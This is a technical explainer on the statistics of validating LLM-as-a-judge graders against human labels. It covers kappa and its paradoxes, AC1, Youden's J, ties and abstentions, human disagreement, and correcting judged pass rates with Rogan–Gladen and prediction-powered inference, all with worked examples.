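Correlation = C / √[h(1 − h) × j(1 − j)]

κ = 2C / [h(1 − j) + j(1 − h)]

Kappa equals the correlation when the judge and the humans have the same pass rate, and is closer to zero otherwise. For the lenient judge, C is 0.475 − 0.40 = 0.075, so the correlation is 0.375 and kappa is 0.30. A correlation of 1 between pass/fail labels means that every label matches, and −1 means that none does.

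Rao and Callison-Burch point out that this correlation has five common names on pass/fail labels: Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. These are all the same number, so reporting several of them adds no evidence. Their survey of 24 papers on judges doesn't show that this mistake is common, because the papers that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the measures do differ.

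None of these measures shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. A strict judge that failed 65 good outputs and passed 5 bad ones would also have a kappa of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.375. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise publishing all four counts in the table. Readers can also use those counts to correct the pass rate.

### The gap between agreement and kappa

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks in which a judge chooses between two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

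| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 points |

On MT-Bench, the gap was between about 34 and 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and make its universality a headline finding. But subtracting kappa from observed agreement gives

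pₒ − κ = pₑ(1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

Observed agreement is higher than Cohen's kappa for any imperfect judge when chance agreement is above zero, so we learn nothing about the 21 judges from finding this gap in all of them. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that the gap follows from Cohen's formula, and present its measured size as their contribution. The size depends on chance agreement as well as on the judge's errors. At an observed agreement of 0.85, the gap is 7.5 points if chance agreement is one third, 15 points if it is one half and 35 points if it is 0.70.

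The reported MT-Bench gaps between observed agreement and kappa are too large for the stated chance agreement. The paper says that the human labels (A is better, B is better or tie) are balanced and that chance agreement is about one third. An observed agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 would then give a kappa of 0.70 to 0.78, but the paper gives 0.48. The reported pairs of observed agreement and kappa would require a chance agreement of 0.66 to 0.72. The paper also says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it.

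A likely explanation is that the two measures cover different comparisons. Raw agreement leaves out the ones that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, although the paper doesn't say so. The paper's alpha values support this, because they are lower than kappa for all 21 judges on MT-Bench but identical to three decimals on RewardBench, which has no ties. Alpha is lower than kappa when judges and humans use the labels at different rates, which would happen if judges seldom called a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), for example, GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of the single-turn queries.

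The original MT-Bench results show how much ties matter. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported agreement both with and without them. For the first turn of each conversation:

| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without ties | 85% | 81% |
| Agreement with ties | 66% | 63% |
| Kappa with ties, if chance agreement is one third | 0.49 | 0.45 |

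The drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.49 is 36 points, close to the gaps that Norman and colleagues found. Counting ties accounts for 19 of those points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17. So around half of their MT-Bench gap may have nothing to do with chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a study with a smaller gap of 21 points on a single dataset. Its observed agreement was 0.80 and its kappa was 0.59, which implies a chance agreement of 0.51.

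The advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is still sound, but raw agreement does not always exaggerate by "33 to 41 points". A judge with a kappa of about 0.45 on MT-Bench is not necessarily worse than a person, since two humans agree with each other about that well. People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, so no judge can agree closely with all of them.

Norman and colleagues also found that judges ranked differently on different benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the 20th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench ranking is uncertain, because the kappas of the fifth and fifteenth judges differ by only 0.03. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but each kappa probably has a standard error of at least 0.015, and more if we account for the benchmark having only 80 questions. The fall on JudgeBench is too large to be noise. Llama's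 kappa there was 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.05, and the best judge's was 0.88. A judge can therefore match human preferences about as well as other judges do and still be poor at recognising correct answers.

### Judges that repeat themselves but favour a position

Researchers can also check whether a judge agrees with itself. Norman and colleagues showed judges the same pairs of answers several times and used alpha to measure how consistent the verdicts were. They also showed every pair in both orders, so a judge with no position bias should choose each position equally often.

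Two judges were very consistent but clearly biased. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 between repeated runs on MT-Bench, the highest of any judge, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and chose the answer in its favoured position about 62% of the time. Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, but all the judges ran at temperature 0, where verdicts are expected to be nearly identical whether or not they are right. Repeating a test measures random error and can't reveal a bias that is the same every time.

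A grader with little overall preference for a position can also give unstable verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had almost no net preference (about 52% to 48%), but it changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs when the order changed, nearly as often as Qwen (18.9%). Its changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some were probably random, since its alpha between identical runs was only 0.888. An evaluator should therefore report how often verdicts change with order as well as the net preference.

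Zheng and colleagues dealt with position bias by running the judge twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if both verdicts agreed. They counted every other result as a tie. This prevents position alone from deciding a winner, but it makes agreement without ties harder to interpret, because that figure leaves out the least stable verdicts. On votes from Chatbot Arena, an early Claude model agreed with humans 84% of the time without ties, almost as often as GPT-4 at 87%. But Claude's figure covered only 48% of the comparisons, while GPT-4's covered 63%. With ties included, agreement was 53% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4.

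### Ties, abstentions and pooled criteria

The same problem arises when a judge may answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch found that papers handle ties, refusals and invalid answers in different ways and almost never present the choice as deliberate. They give an example with 100 decisions about whether an output meets a criterion. The judge and the human each mark 20 as "cannot assess", and between them they do so on 30. There are three common ways to score the results:

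| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Decisions used | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count as a fail | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third label | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Each row estimates a different quantity. Leaving out abstentions measures agreement only where both graders gave an answer. If they abstain on the hardest outputs, the result will overstate agreement on the full set. Counting abstentions as fails makes sense if an output must be shown to meet the criterion, but it hides whether the judge found a fault or couldn't tell. Treating abstention as a third label keeps that distinction and counts a disagreement when only one grader abstains. Kappa varies little in this example, but a judge that abstained on most of the difficult outputs could look much better under the first method. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the share of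 decisions covered along with the agreement on them.

Pooling several criteria also changes what kappa measures. If a judge marks seven criteria on every output, kappa can be calculated from all the marks together or separately for each criterion. A pooled kappa gives most weight to whatever produces most of the marks, and it can hide a criterion on which the judge does badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The seven safety criteria included whether a reply validated a delusion and whether it failed to refer the user to help. Overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. For single criteria, it ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini. Kimi's overall figure doesn't show that, on at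 least one criterion, its agreement with the human consensus was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

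## Why can kappa be low when graders almost always agree?

In most safety tests the great majority of outputs pass, so a judge and a human reviewer can agree on nearly every label and still have a low kappa. The low figure can come mostly from the rarity of failures, or the judge can be bad at finding them.

Suppose reviewers label 200 outputs and find 15 failures. Two judges each agree with them on 90% of the outputs:

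| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human both pass | 166.5 | 175 |
| Only the judge fails it (false alarm) | 18.5 | 10 |
| Only the human fails it (missed failure) | 1.5 | 10 |
| Judge and human both fail | 13.5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 78.9% | 86.1% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Judge A has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. Its column shows the average result, which is why some counts include half an output. A judge with the same error rates had a kappa of 0.80 on the balanced data in the previous section.

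### The two paradoxes

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein, a physician, and Domenic Cicchetti, a psychologist, described two paradoxes of kappa that arise in tables like these. The first is that agreement can be high while kappa is low. The second, as *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains, is that when two pairs of graders have the same observed agreement, the pair with more similar overall pass rates can have the lower kappa. Here, judge B passes the same number of outputs as the humans and judge A passes 17 fewer, yet A's kappa is almost twice B's.

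Both effects come from chance agreement. When two graders each pass more than 90% of outputs, they would agree on most of them even if they labelled at random at those rates, so their actual agreement can exceed chance by only a little. For judge B the maximum is 13.9 percentage points above chance, so one more percentage point of agreement, or two outputs, adds 7 points to kappa. On balanced data it would add 2. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly treat kappa as a rescaled accuracy that small changes can push to zero or below when one label is very rare.

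Judge A's kappa depends heavily on how common failures are, even if its error rates never change:

| Share of outputs that truly fail | Observed agreement | Kappa | Share of judge A's "fail" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.72 | 69% |
| 7.5% | 90% | 0.53 | 42% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 8% |

The last column suggests that the fall in kappa partly reflects a real problem for anyone who acts on a single verdict. When only 1% of outputs fail, 11 of every 12 outputs that judge A flags are good. Werner Vach, a biostatistician, argued in 2005 that critics had exaggerated the problem of kappa's dependence on prevalence. The critics' objection is stronger when someone uses kappa to compare judges tested on different data, since a judge can look worse just because its test had fewer failures.

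Judge B's low kappa is justified, because B catches only 5 of the 15 failures. Its 90% agreement comes almost entirely from passing good outputs. B misses 10 failures and raises 10 false alarms, but the false alarms are a small share of the 185 good outputs, while the missed failures are two-thirds of the bad ones.

You can see this without any chance correction by calculating agreement separately for each label, as *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends. Specific agreement on fails is twice the number of outputs that both graders failed, divided by the total number of fail labels they gave. Judge B and the humans gave 30 fail labels between them, and 10 of these were on outputs that both failed, so their specific agreement on fails is 33%. For judge A it is 57%. Specific agreement on passes is almost the same for the two judges, at 94% and 95%.

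### The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa

Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa that stay high when agreement is high. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced the *prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK) in 1993. They separated out two features of the table that affect kappa. The *bias index*, as the statistics notes *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations* define it, is the difference between the two graders' rates of giving a label. The *prevalence index* is the difference between the shares of joint passes and joint fails. Call them BI and PI. Then

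κ = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

where PABAK = 2pₒ − 1

For judge B, BI is 0 and PI is 0.85, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.7225)/(1 − 0.7225), or 0.28. The formula accounts for both paradoxes because a large PI lowers kappa and a large BI raises it.

PABAK is meant to remove the effect of the mix of outputs, so that studies with different mixes can be compared. It averages the two agreement cells, and likewise the two disagreement cells. Judge B's 175 joint passes and 5 joint fails become 90 of each, which turns B's table into the balanced one from the previous section and gives the same score, 0.80. But B saw only 15 failures and missed 10 of them, so the data don't show that it could recognise 90. PABAK is also observed agreement on another scale, so judges A and B must get the same score.

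### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a more ambitious replacement. His 2008 paper, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts with an example in which two raters both marked 118 of 125 cases as positive and disagreed on the other seven. They agreed 94% of the time, but Scott's pi was −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd because such raters should count as highly reliable.

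The alternative rests on a model of how people rate. On each case, a rater either knows the right answer or tosses a fair coin. Agreement is due to chance only if at least one of the two tossed a coin, and in that event they agree half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of cases on which somebody guessed. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. This equals 1 when the labels split evenly, as they would if everyone guessed, and 0 when all the labels are the same. The result is

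AC1 = [pₒ − 2π(1 − π)] / [1 − 2π(1 − π)]

Suppose two graders each guess on 20% of outputs, independently, so both know the answer on 64%. On the other 36% they agree half the time, which adds 18% and brings observed agreement to 82%. Gwet's AC1 is meant to estimate how often both graders know the answer, after excluding the outputs where they agree by chance. Here that is 0.64/(1 − 0.18), or 0.78. If every output is good, each grader passes 90% of them, and AC1 matches this target while kappa is 0. If half the outputs are good, AC1 and kappa are both 0.64. Under this model, AC1 is accurate when one label is very rare and too low when the labels are balanced.

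The weak point is the coin. A grader who guesses with a fair coin makes mistakes equally often on good and bad outputs. Judge B wrongly fails 5% of the good outputs and wrongly passes 67% of the bad ones, so it cannot be the kind of grader that the model describes. Language models used as judges often have a consistent lean of this sort. For them the model's reassurance is misplaced:

| | Failures caught | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
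|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 13.5 of 15 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Judge B | 5 of 15 | 90% | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 of 15 | 92.5% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

AC1 puts the three judges in the reverse of the order that a safety team would want.

Vach and Gerke (2023) identify the cause in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. For two graders who pass outputs independently at the same rate π, AC1 uses 2π(1 − π) as the chance of agreement, but this is the probability that they *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. At a fixed level of observed agreement, it rises as one label becomes rarer, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. Two graders who each pass 92.5% of outputs at random would have an AC1 of 0.84, not far below judge B's. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each give 90%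 positive ratings and disagree as often as those rates allow, which gives a kappa of −0.11 but an AC1 of 0.76.

The scores in the table are a problem for AC1 even if its formula resembles expected disagreement only by coincidence. Gwet could fairly argue that it does, since the formula comes from the coin model. Gwet also claims that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke object that this bias is the distance from a "true" value defined by Gwet's own model, so AC1 would be expected to come closer to it. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful in some other way.

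The dispute matters because AC1 has become popular. Vach and Gerke attribute part of its spread to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a case study that Gwet co-wrote. It compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. Some researchers have since been criticized for still using kappa, and Vach and Gerke regard this criticism as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

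Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) give the same advice for AI evaluation in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, where they graded answers from legal research systems on a four-point scale. They recommend AC2, the version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, when ratings are skewed. For GPT-4o, their best judge, kappa was 0.35 and AC2 was 0.78. Most of that gap comes from partial credit rather than skew, because the kappa they used gave none, and Krippendorff's alpha, which can give it, was already 0.70.

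### Youden's J as a way to choose judges

If the human labels are close to the truth, a team can drop chance correction and look at the judge's error rates directly. *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0.80 for judge A, 0.28 for judge B and 0 for the judge that passes everything. J doesn't change when failures become rarer, because it uses the error rate within each class.

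Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, most of them at Meta, argue that J is the right criterion for choosing a judge whose verdicts will be used to compare models. If a model's true pass rate is θ, the judge's average pass rate is

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

If two models' true rates differ by Δ, subtracting one such expression from the other leaves J × Δ. Judge A shrinks a true difference of 10 points to 8, and judge B shrinks it to 2.8. For reporting, Collot and colleagues prefer *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, and its scale is familiar, with a random judge scoring 0.5.

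They reject kappa because it measures consistency between two graders, whereas someone choosing a judge needs to know how accurate the judge is. They also reject the F1 score, a common summary in machine learning, because it ignores one of the four cells of the table and changes if the team swaps which label it calls positive.

To test the idea, they simulated 100,000 choices among three random judges, each ranking five models by how often the models broke rules. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best ranker 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. However, they drew the judges' error rates evenly from 0 to 1, so half the judges were worse than chance, unlike the shortlist a real team would have. The simulation also left out kappa and correlation, so it doesn't show that J is better than either.

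The argument also leaves out how much a judge's marks vary by chance. How easily a judge detects a difference depends on that variation as well as on how far the judge shrinks the difference. In one of the paper's examples, 200 of 1,000 outputs break a rule. One judge flags 50 of the violations and 20 of the clean outputs, for a J of 0.225. A more cautious judge flags 40 violations and no clean outputs, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better, but it flags 7% of outputs and the cautious one flags 4%, so the first judge's flag rate has a standard error about 30% larger. The cautious judge needs about a quarter fewer outputs to tell apart two models with violation rates near 20%, if each model is judged on a separate sample of outputs.

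The ratio of signal to noise is proportional to the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, which is 0.41 for the cautious judge and 0.35 for the other. In the paper's other example, one judge has a much higher J (0.61 to 0.49), but the correlations are nearly equal (0.43 and 0.42). So if a team knows roughly how common failures will be, correlation on data with that mix is a better guide to how well a judge can separate models. J is the better summary when the mix is unknown or will change. Judge A scores higher than judge B on both measures.

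J is also hard to measure precisely when one class has few examples. Judge B's specificity of 5 in 15 has a 95% Wilson interval of 15% to 58%. For judge A, J has a standard error of 0.08 with 200 labels that include 15 failures, and it would be 0.04 if the labels were split evenly between passes and failures. Collot and colleagues note that even splits are hard to get in practice, since failures are rare and reviewers don't know which outputs are failures until they have labelled them.

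A judge's J can also vary with the model whose answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Its J was 0.38 on answers by one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.09 (with an interval that included zero) on answers by another, Gemma 3 12B. A second judge showed a similar gap on biology, but on mathematics questions neither judge's J clearly differed between the two models. Collot and colleagues list stable error rates among their assumptions. A team should therefore measure J separately for each model it plans to compare.

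### How much agreement is enough?

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the bands:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

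Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary but offered them as a useful guideline. On their scale, judge A's agreement is "substantial" when half the outputs fail, "moderate" when 7.5% do and "slight" when 1% do, although the judge is the same throughout. If a team applies the scale to AC1 instead of kappa, judge B's agreement goes from "fair" to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke warn against this, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

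A team can set a better requirement by starting from how it will use the verdicts. Suppose a company uses a judge to screen 10,000 replies a week before customers see them, and 750 of them are bad. Judge A lets through 75 bad replies and holds back 925 good ones. Judge B lets through 500 bad replies and holds back 500 good ones. Both make 1,000 mistakes, so their agreement is the same, but A is the better choice if a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm, as it will for most companies.

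Suppose the company wants at most 1% of the replies that reach customers to be bad. If the judge passes 90% of the 9,250 good replies, or 8,325, it can let through no more than 84 bad ones. That requires a specificity of at least 0.89. Judge A just meets this, and judge B falls far short. But the 15 failures in the sample are too few to show that any judge meets this requirement, because even a judge that caught all 15 would have a Wilson interval starting at 80%. The company would need at least 31 labelled failures, and the judge would have to catch them all. The company couldn't have worked out the required specificity or the number of failures from a kappa threshold.

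A team that only wants to compare models can use a much weaker judge and compensate by grading more outputs. At a 7.5% failure rate, detecting the same difference takes about four times as many outputs with judge B as with judge A, which may still be cheaper than paying people to grade. This works only if judge B's error rates are the same for both models.

### When the humans disagree with each other

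All of this treats the human label as the truth, but in practice reviewers disagree. Many reports take the agreement between two humans as the highest agreement a judge could achieve, which is often wrong.

Suppose each output has a correct label and each reviewer gets it wrong 10% of the time, independently. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). A perfect judge would agree with each reviewer 90% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by making fewer random mistakes. The MT-Bench results fit this pattern, since GPT-4 agreed with humans slightly more often than they agreed with one another. A majority vote of three reviewers with this 10% error rate would be right 97% of the time, so the team could also check the judge against that more accurate vote.

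The same gap appears when there is no correct label. If 60% of people think a joke is acceptable and 40% don't, two people drawn at random agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). A judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, which is higher than the human figure even though the judge never gives the answer of the other 40%. Such a score is good evidence that the judge can predict the majority opinion, but not that the majority opinion is the right standard.

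Shared mistakes, by contrast, raise agreement. If human reviewers and the judge both reward confident answers, their agreement will be high on answers that are confidently wrong. Their agreement is then a poor measure of how accurate either the judge or the reviewers are.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a test in *The Alternative Annotator Test* (2025) for whether a judge can replace human annotators, of whom it needs at least three. The analyst sets one annotator aside and checks on each item whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the labels of the rest. A statistical test then decides whether the judge does at least as well as the annotator, with an allowance in the judge's favor because it costs less. The analyst repeats this for each annotator, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the judge as a replacement if it passes against at least half of them.

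The size of the allowance can decide whether the judge wins. Suppose that on 100 outputs the judge does better than an annotator on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on the rest. The judge then trails by 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5. With an allowance of 10 points, the one-sided p-value is 0.09 and the judge doesn't win. With an allowance of 20 points, it wins easily. The team should therefore choose the allowance before it sees any labels.

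The test improves on an agreement figure alone because it compares the judge with people on the same items. But if it scores closeness by matching labels, it shares the weakness of observed agreement when failures are rare. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 10% of outputs at random, and 7.5% of outputs are true failures. A judge that passes everything would be closer than the excluded annotator to the other two on 7.6% of outputs and further on 5.6%. With 200 outputs and an allowance of 10 points, this useless judge would almost certainly pass the test. Running the test separately on outputs that most annotators failed would expose it.

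### When more than one label is defensible

Even careful reviewers disagree on some outputs, because the criterion allows more than one reading. For example, they may differ on whether a reply is "disrespectful" if it quotes an insult in order to criticise it. Guerdan and colleagues call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). They argue that the usual procedure, in which each reviewer must choose a single label, can lead a team to choose the wrong LLM judge. People and models may understand an output in the same way but pick different labels when they can give only one. They propose asking reviewers for a *response set*, meaning every label they consider reasonable.

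In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 60 can only defensibly pass, 20 can only defensibly fail, and the other 20 could defensibly get either label. Reviewers who must choose one label fail 16 of these last 20. One judge labels all the clear outputs correctly and passes all the unclear ones, so it matches the reviewers on 84 outputs. A second judge gets four clear outputs wrong but fails all the unclear ones, so it matches them on 92. The usual procedure, which picks the judge that matches the reviewers most often, would select the second judge. Measured against response sets, which include every defensible label for each output, the first judge makes no errors and the second makes four.

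Collecting response sets takes more of the reviewers' time, and a reviewer who marks everything as defensible makes every judge look good, so it is probably worth trying on a sample first. Single labels are enough if few outputs in the sample have more than one reasonable label. If many do, the team can rewrite the criterion to settle the common cases, such as whether quoted insults count.

Where it can't, the pass rate has no single true value. In the example, it is 60% if an output must clearly pass and 80% if a pass only has to be defensible. More reviewers would make each figure more precise but wouldn't bring the two closer together, so the team has to choose one rule or report both figures.

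## Can a pass rate be corrected for the judge's mistakes?

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs but also 30% of bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. If it passes 60% of a model's outputs, a team that knows these error rates can calculate that only 50% of the outputs are good. In practice, the team must estimate the error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that both the judge and humans have labelled. The correction removes the judge's bias but adds uncertainty, sometimes so much that the human labels alone would have given a better estimate. The usual methods all assume the human labels are correct.

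### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Let θ be the true pass rate and p the judged rate, the share of outputs that the judge passes. With J again standing for sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the earlier formula for the judge's average pass rate becomes

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

For this judge, J is 0.6 and p = 0.6θ + 0.3. A model that gets everything wrong scores 30%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The judged rate is too high for models with a true rate below 75% and too low for those above it. As before, the judge multiplies gaps between models by J, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points.

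Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. With p = 0.6, the formula gives 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

The formula can give impossible answers. If this judge passed only 28% of a model's outputs, the corrected rate would be −3%, which analysts usually report as zero. If J is zero, the judge's verdicts contain no information about θ.

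### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the judged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. A small error in p changes θ by 1/J times as much. For an error in specificity the factor is (1 − θ)/J, and for an error in sensitivity it is −θ/J. Squaring each factor, multiplying it by the variance of the estimate and adding up gives

Variance of corrected rate = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

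Here n is the number of judged outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly failing and truly passing outputs in the calibration set.

Suppose the team has 1,000 judged outputs and a calibration set with 100 outputs of each kind. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225, which add up to 0.00099. Dividing by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00275. The standard error is 5.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The ordinary interval around the judged rate is much narrower, from 57% to 63%, but it misses the true rate of 50%.

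Lee and colleagues adjust the corrected interval for small samples by adding imaginary passes and fails, as the Agresti–Coull method does for a single pass rate. The adjustment makes little difference here, giving an interval of 39.4% to 60.3%. They simulated a judge with these error rates 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. The adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate. The interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few pass rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out.

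Judging more outputs would barely narrow the interval, because about three-quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the interval would run from 41% to 59%. Doubling the calibration set to 400 labels would narrow it slightly more, to between 42% and 58%.

The corrected rate can be further from the truth than the raw one. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner that the correction can increase the average squared error. For the judge in this example, that happens when the true rate is between about 63% and 87%, where the judge's bias is smaller than the noise that the correction adds. But a team can't tell whether its true rate is in this range without a calibration set, and even there the raw interval can miss the true rate. If the true rate is 65%, the judged rate averages 69%, with a margin of 3 points on each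 side.

### Which outputs should humans label?

The variance formula shows how to divide a fixed number of labels between good and bad outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, with perhaps ten outputs of each kind, to get rough error rates. The team then sets

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

If the true pass rate is 90%, this judge passes 84% of outputs, and the rule divides 200 labels into about 50 bad outputs and 150 good ones. The interval is then ±8.4 points, compared with ±9.7 for an equal split. But a random sample of 200 outputs, with about 20 bad and 180 good, would give an interval just as narrow (±8.3 points). This is because the ideal ratio of bad to good outputs is their ratio in the population times a correction, which is usually modest. Random sampling is also easier, since reviewers would have to read about 500 of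 this model's outputs to find the 50 bad ones the rule calls for.

Looking for bad outputs among those the judge failed distorts the estimates of its error rates. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs from the same model and fails 160. Reviewers read all 160, plus a random 160 of the 840 it passed. They will find about 76 bad outputs, of which the judge failed 70. The judge's specificity will appear to be 92%, but it is actually 70%. The team can correct the estimate with inverse-probability weights.

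### When human labels alone are better

A team with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share the humans passed. At a true rate of 50%, that estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval of 43% to 57%. This is narrower than the corrected interval would be even with unlimited judged outputs.

Lee and colleagues derive when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than the human labels alone, assuming that judged outputs are free and unlimited. With a large random calibration set, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks must be above 0.71. In this example it is 0.61. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true pass rate is 50%, 93% when it is 90% and 99% when it is 99%. The method is therefore least likely to help when failures are rare, which is when teams most want to save on human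 review.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Alpaca-13B, an early open model, with other models. None of the judges met the condition, although the stronger ones came closer (the conference poster includes the same result). GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

In another test on Arena votes, they estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The corrected estimates were much less biased than the raw ones, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

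### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen method wastes information. It uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, although in a random calibration set the share that humans passed is itself an estimate of θ. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that share and uses the judge to adjust it:

Estimate = human pass rate on calibration set + (judge's pass rate on test set − judge's pass rate on calibration set)

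Suppose humans pass 52% of a random calibration set, while the judge passes 62% of it and 60% of the whole test set. The judge's higher pass rate on the calibration set suggests that those outputs were slightly better than the rest, so the estimate falls from 52% to 50%. The judge's leniency cancels out because it affects both of the judge's rates equally. The earlier method of correcting a score from a random subset of a benchmark, using predictions from older models' results, follows the same logic.

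PPI++, a later version, multiplies the bracket by a tuning weight λ. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if λ is 1, it is ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the variance is smallest when

λ = [n/(n + m)] × Jθ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

where m is the size of the calibration set. In practice, the team estimates λ from the data. In the running example it is 0.52, so the 2-point adjustment becomes about 1 point. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on the human labels instead of becoming unstable.

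At the best λ, the variance is

θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)]

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. Here are the methods compared for a true pass rate of 50%, with 1,000 judged outputs and a random calibration set of 200:

| Method | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 points | 91 |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 200 |
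| PPI | 3.4 points | 210 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2.9 points | 291 |

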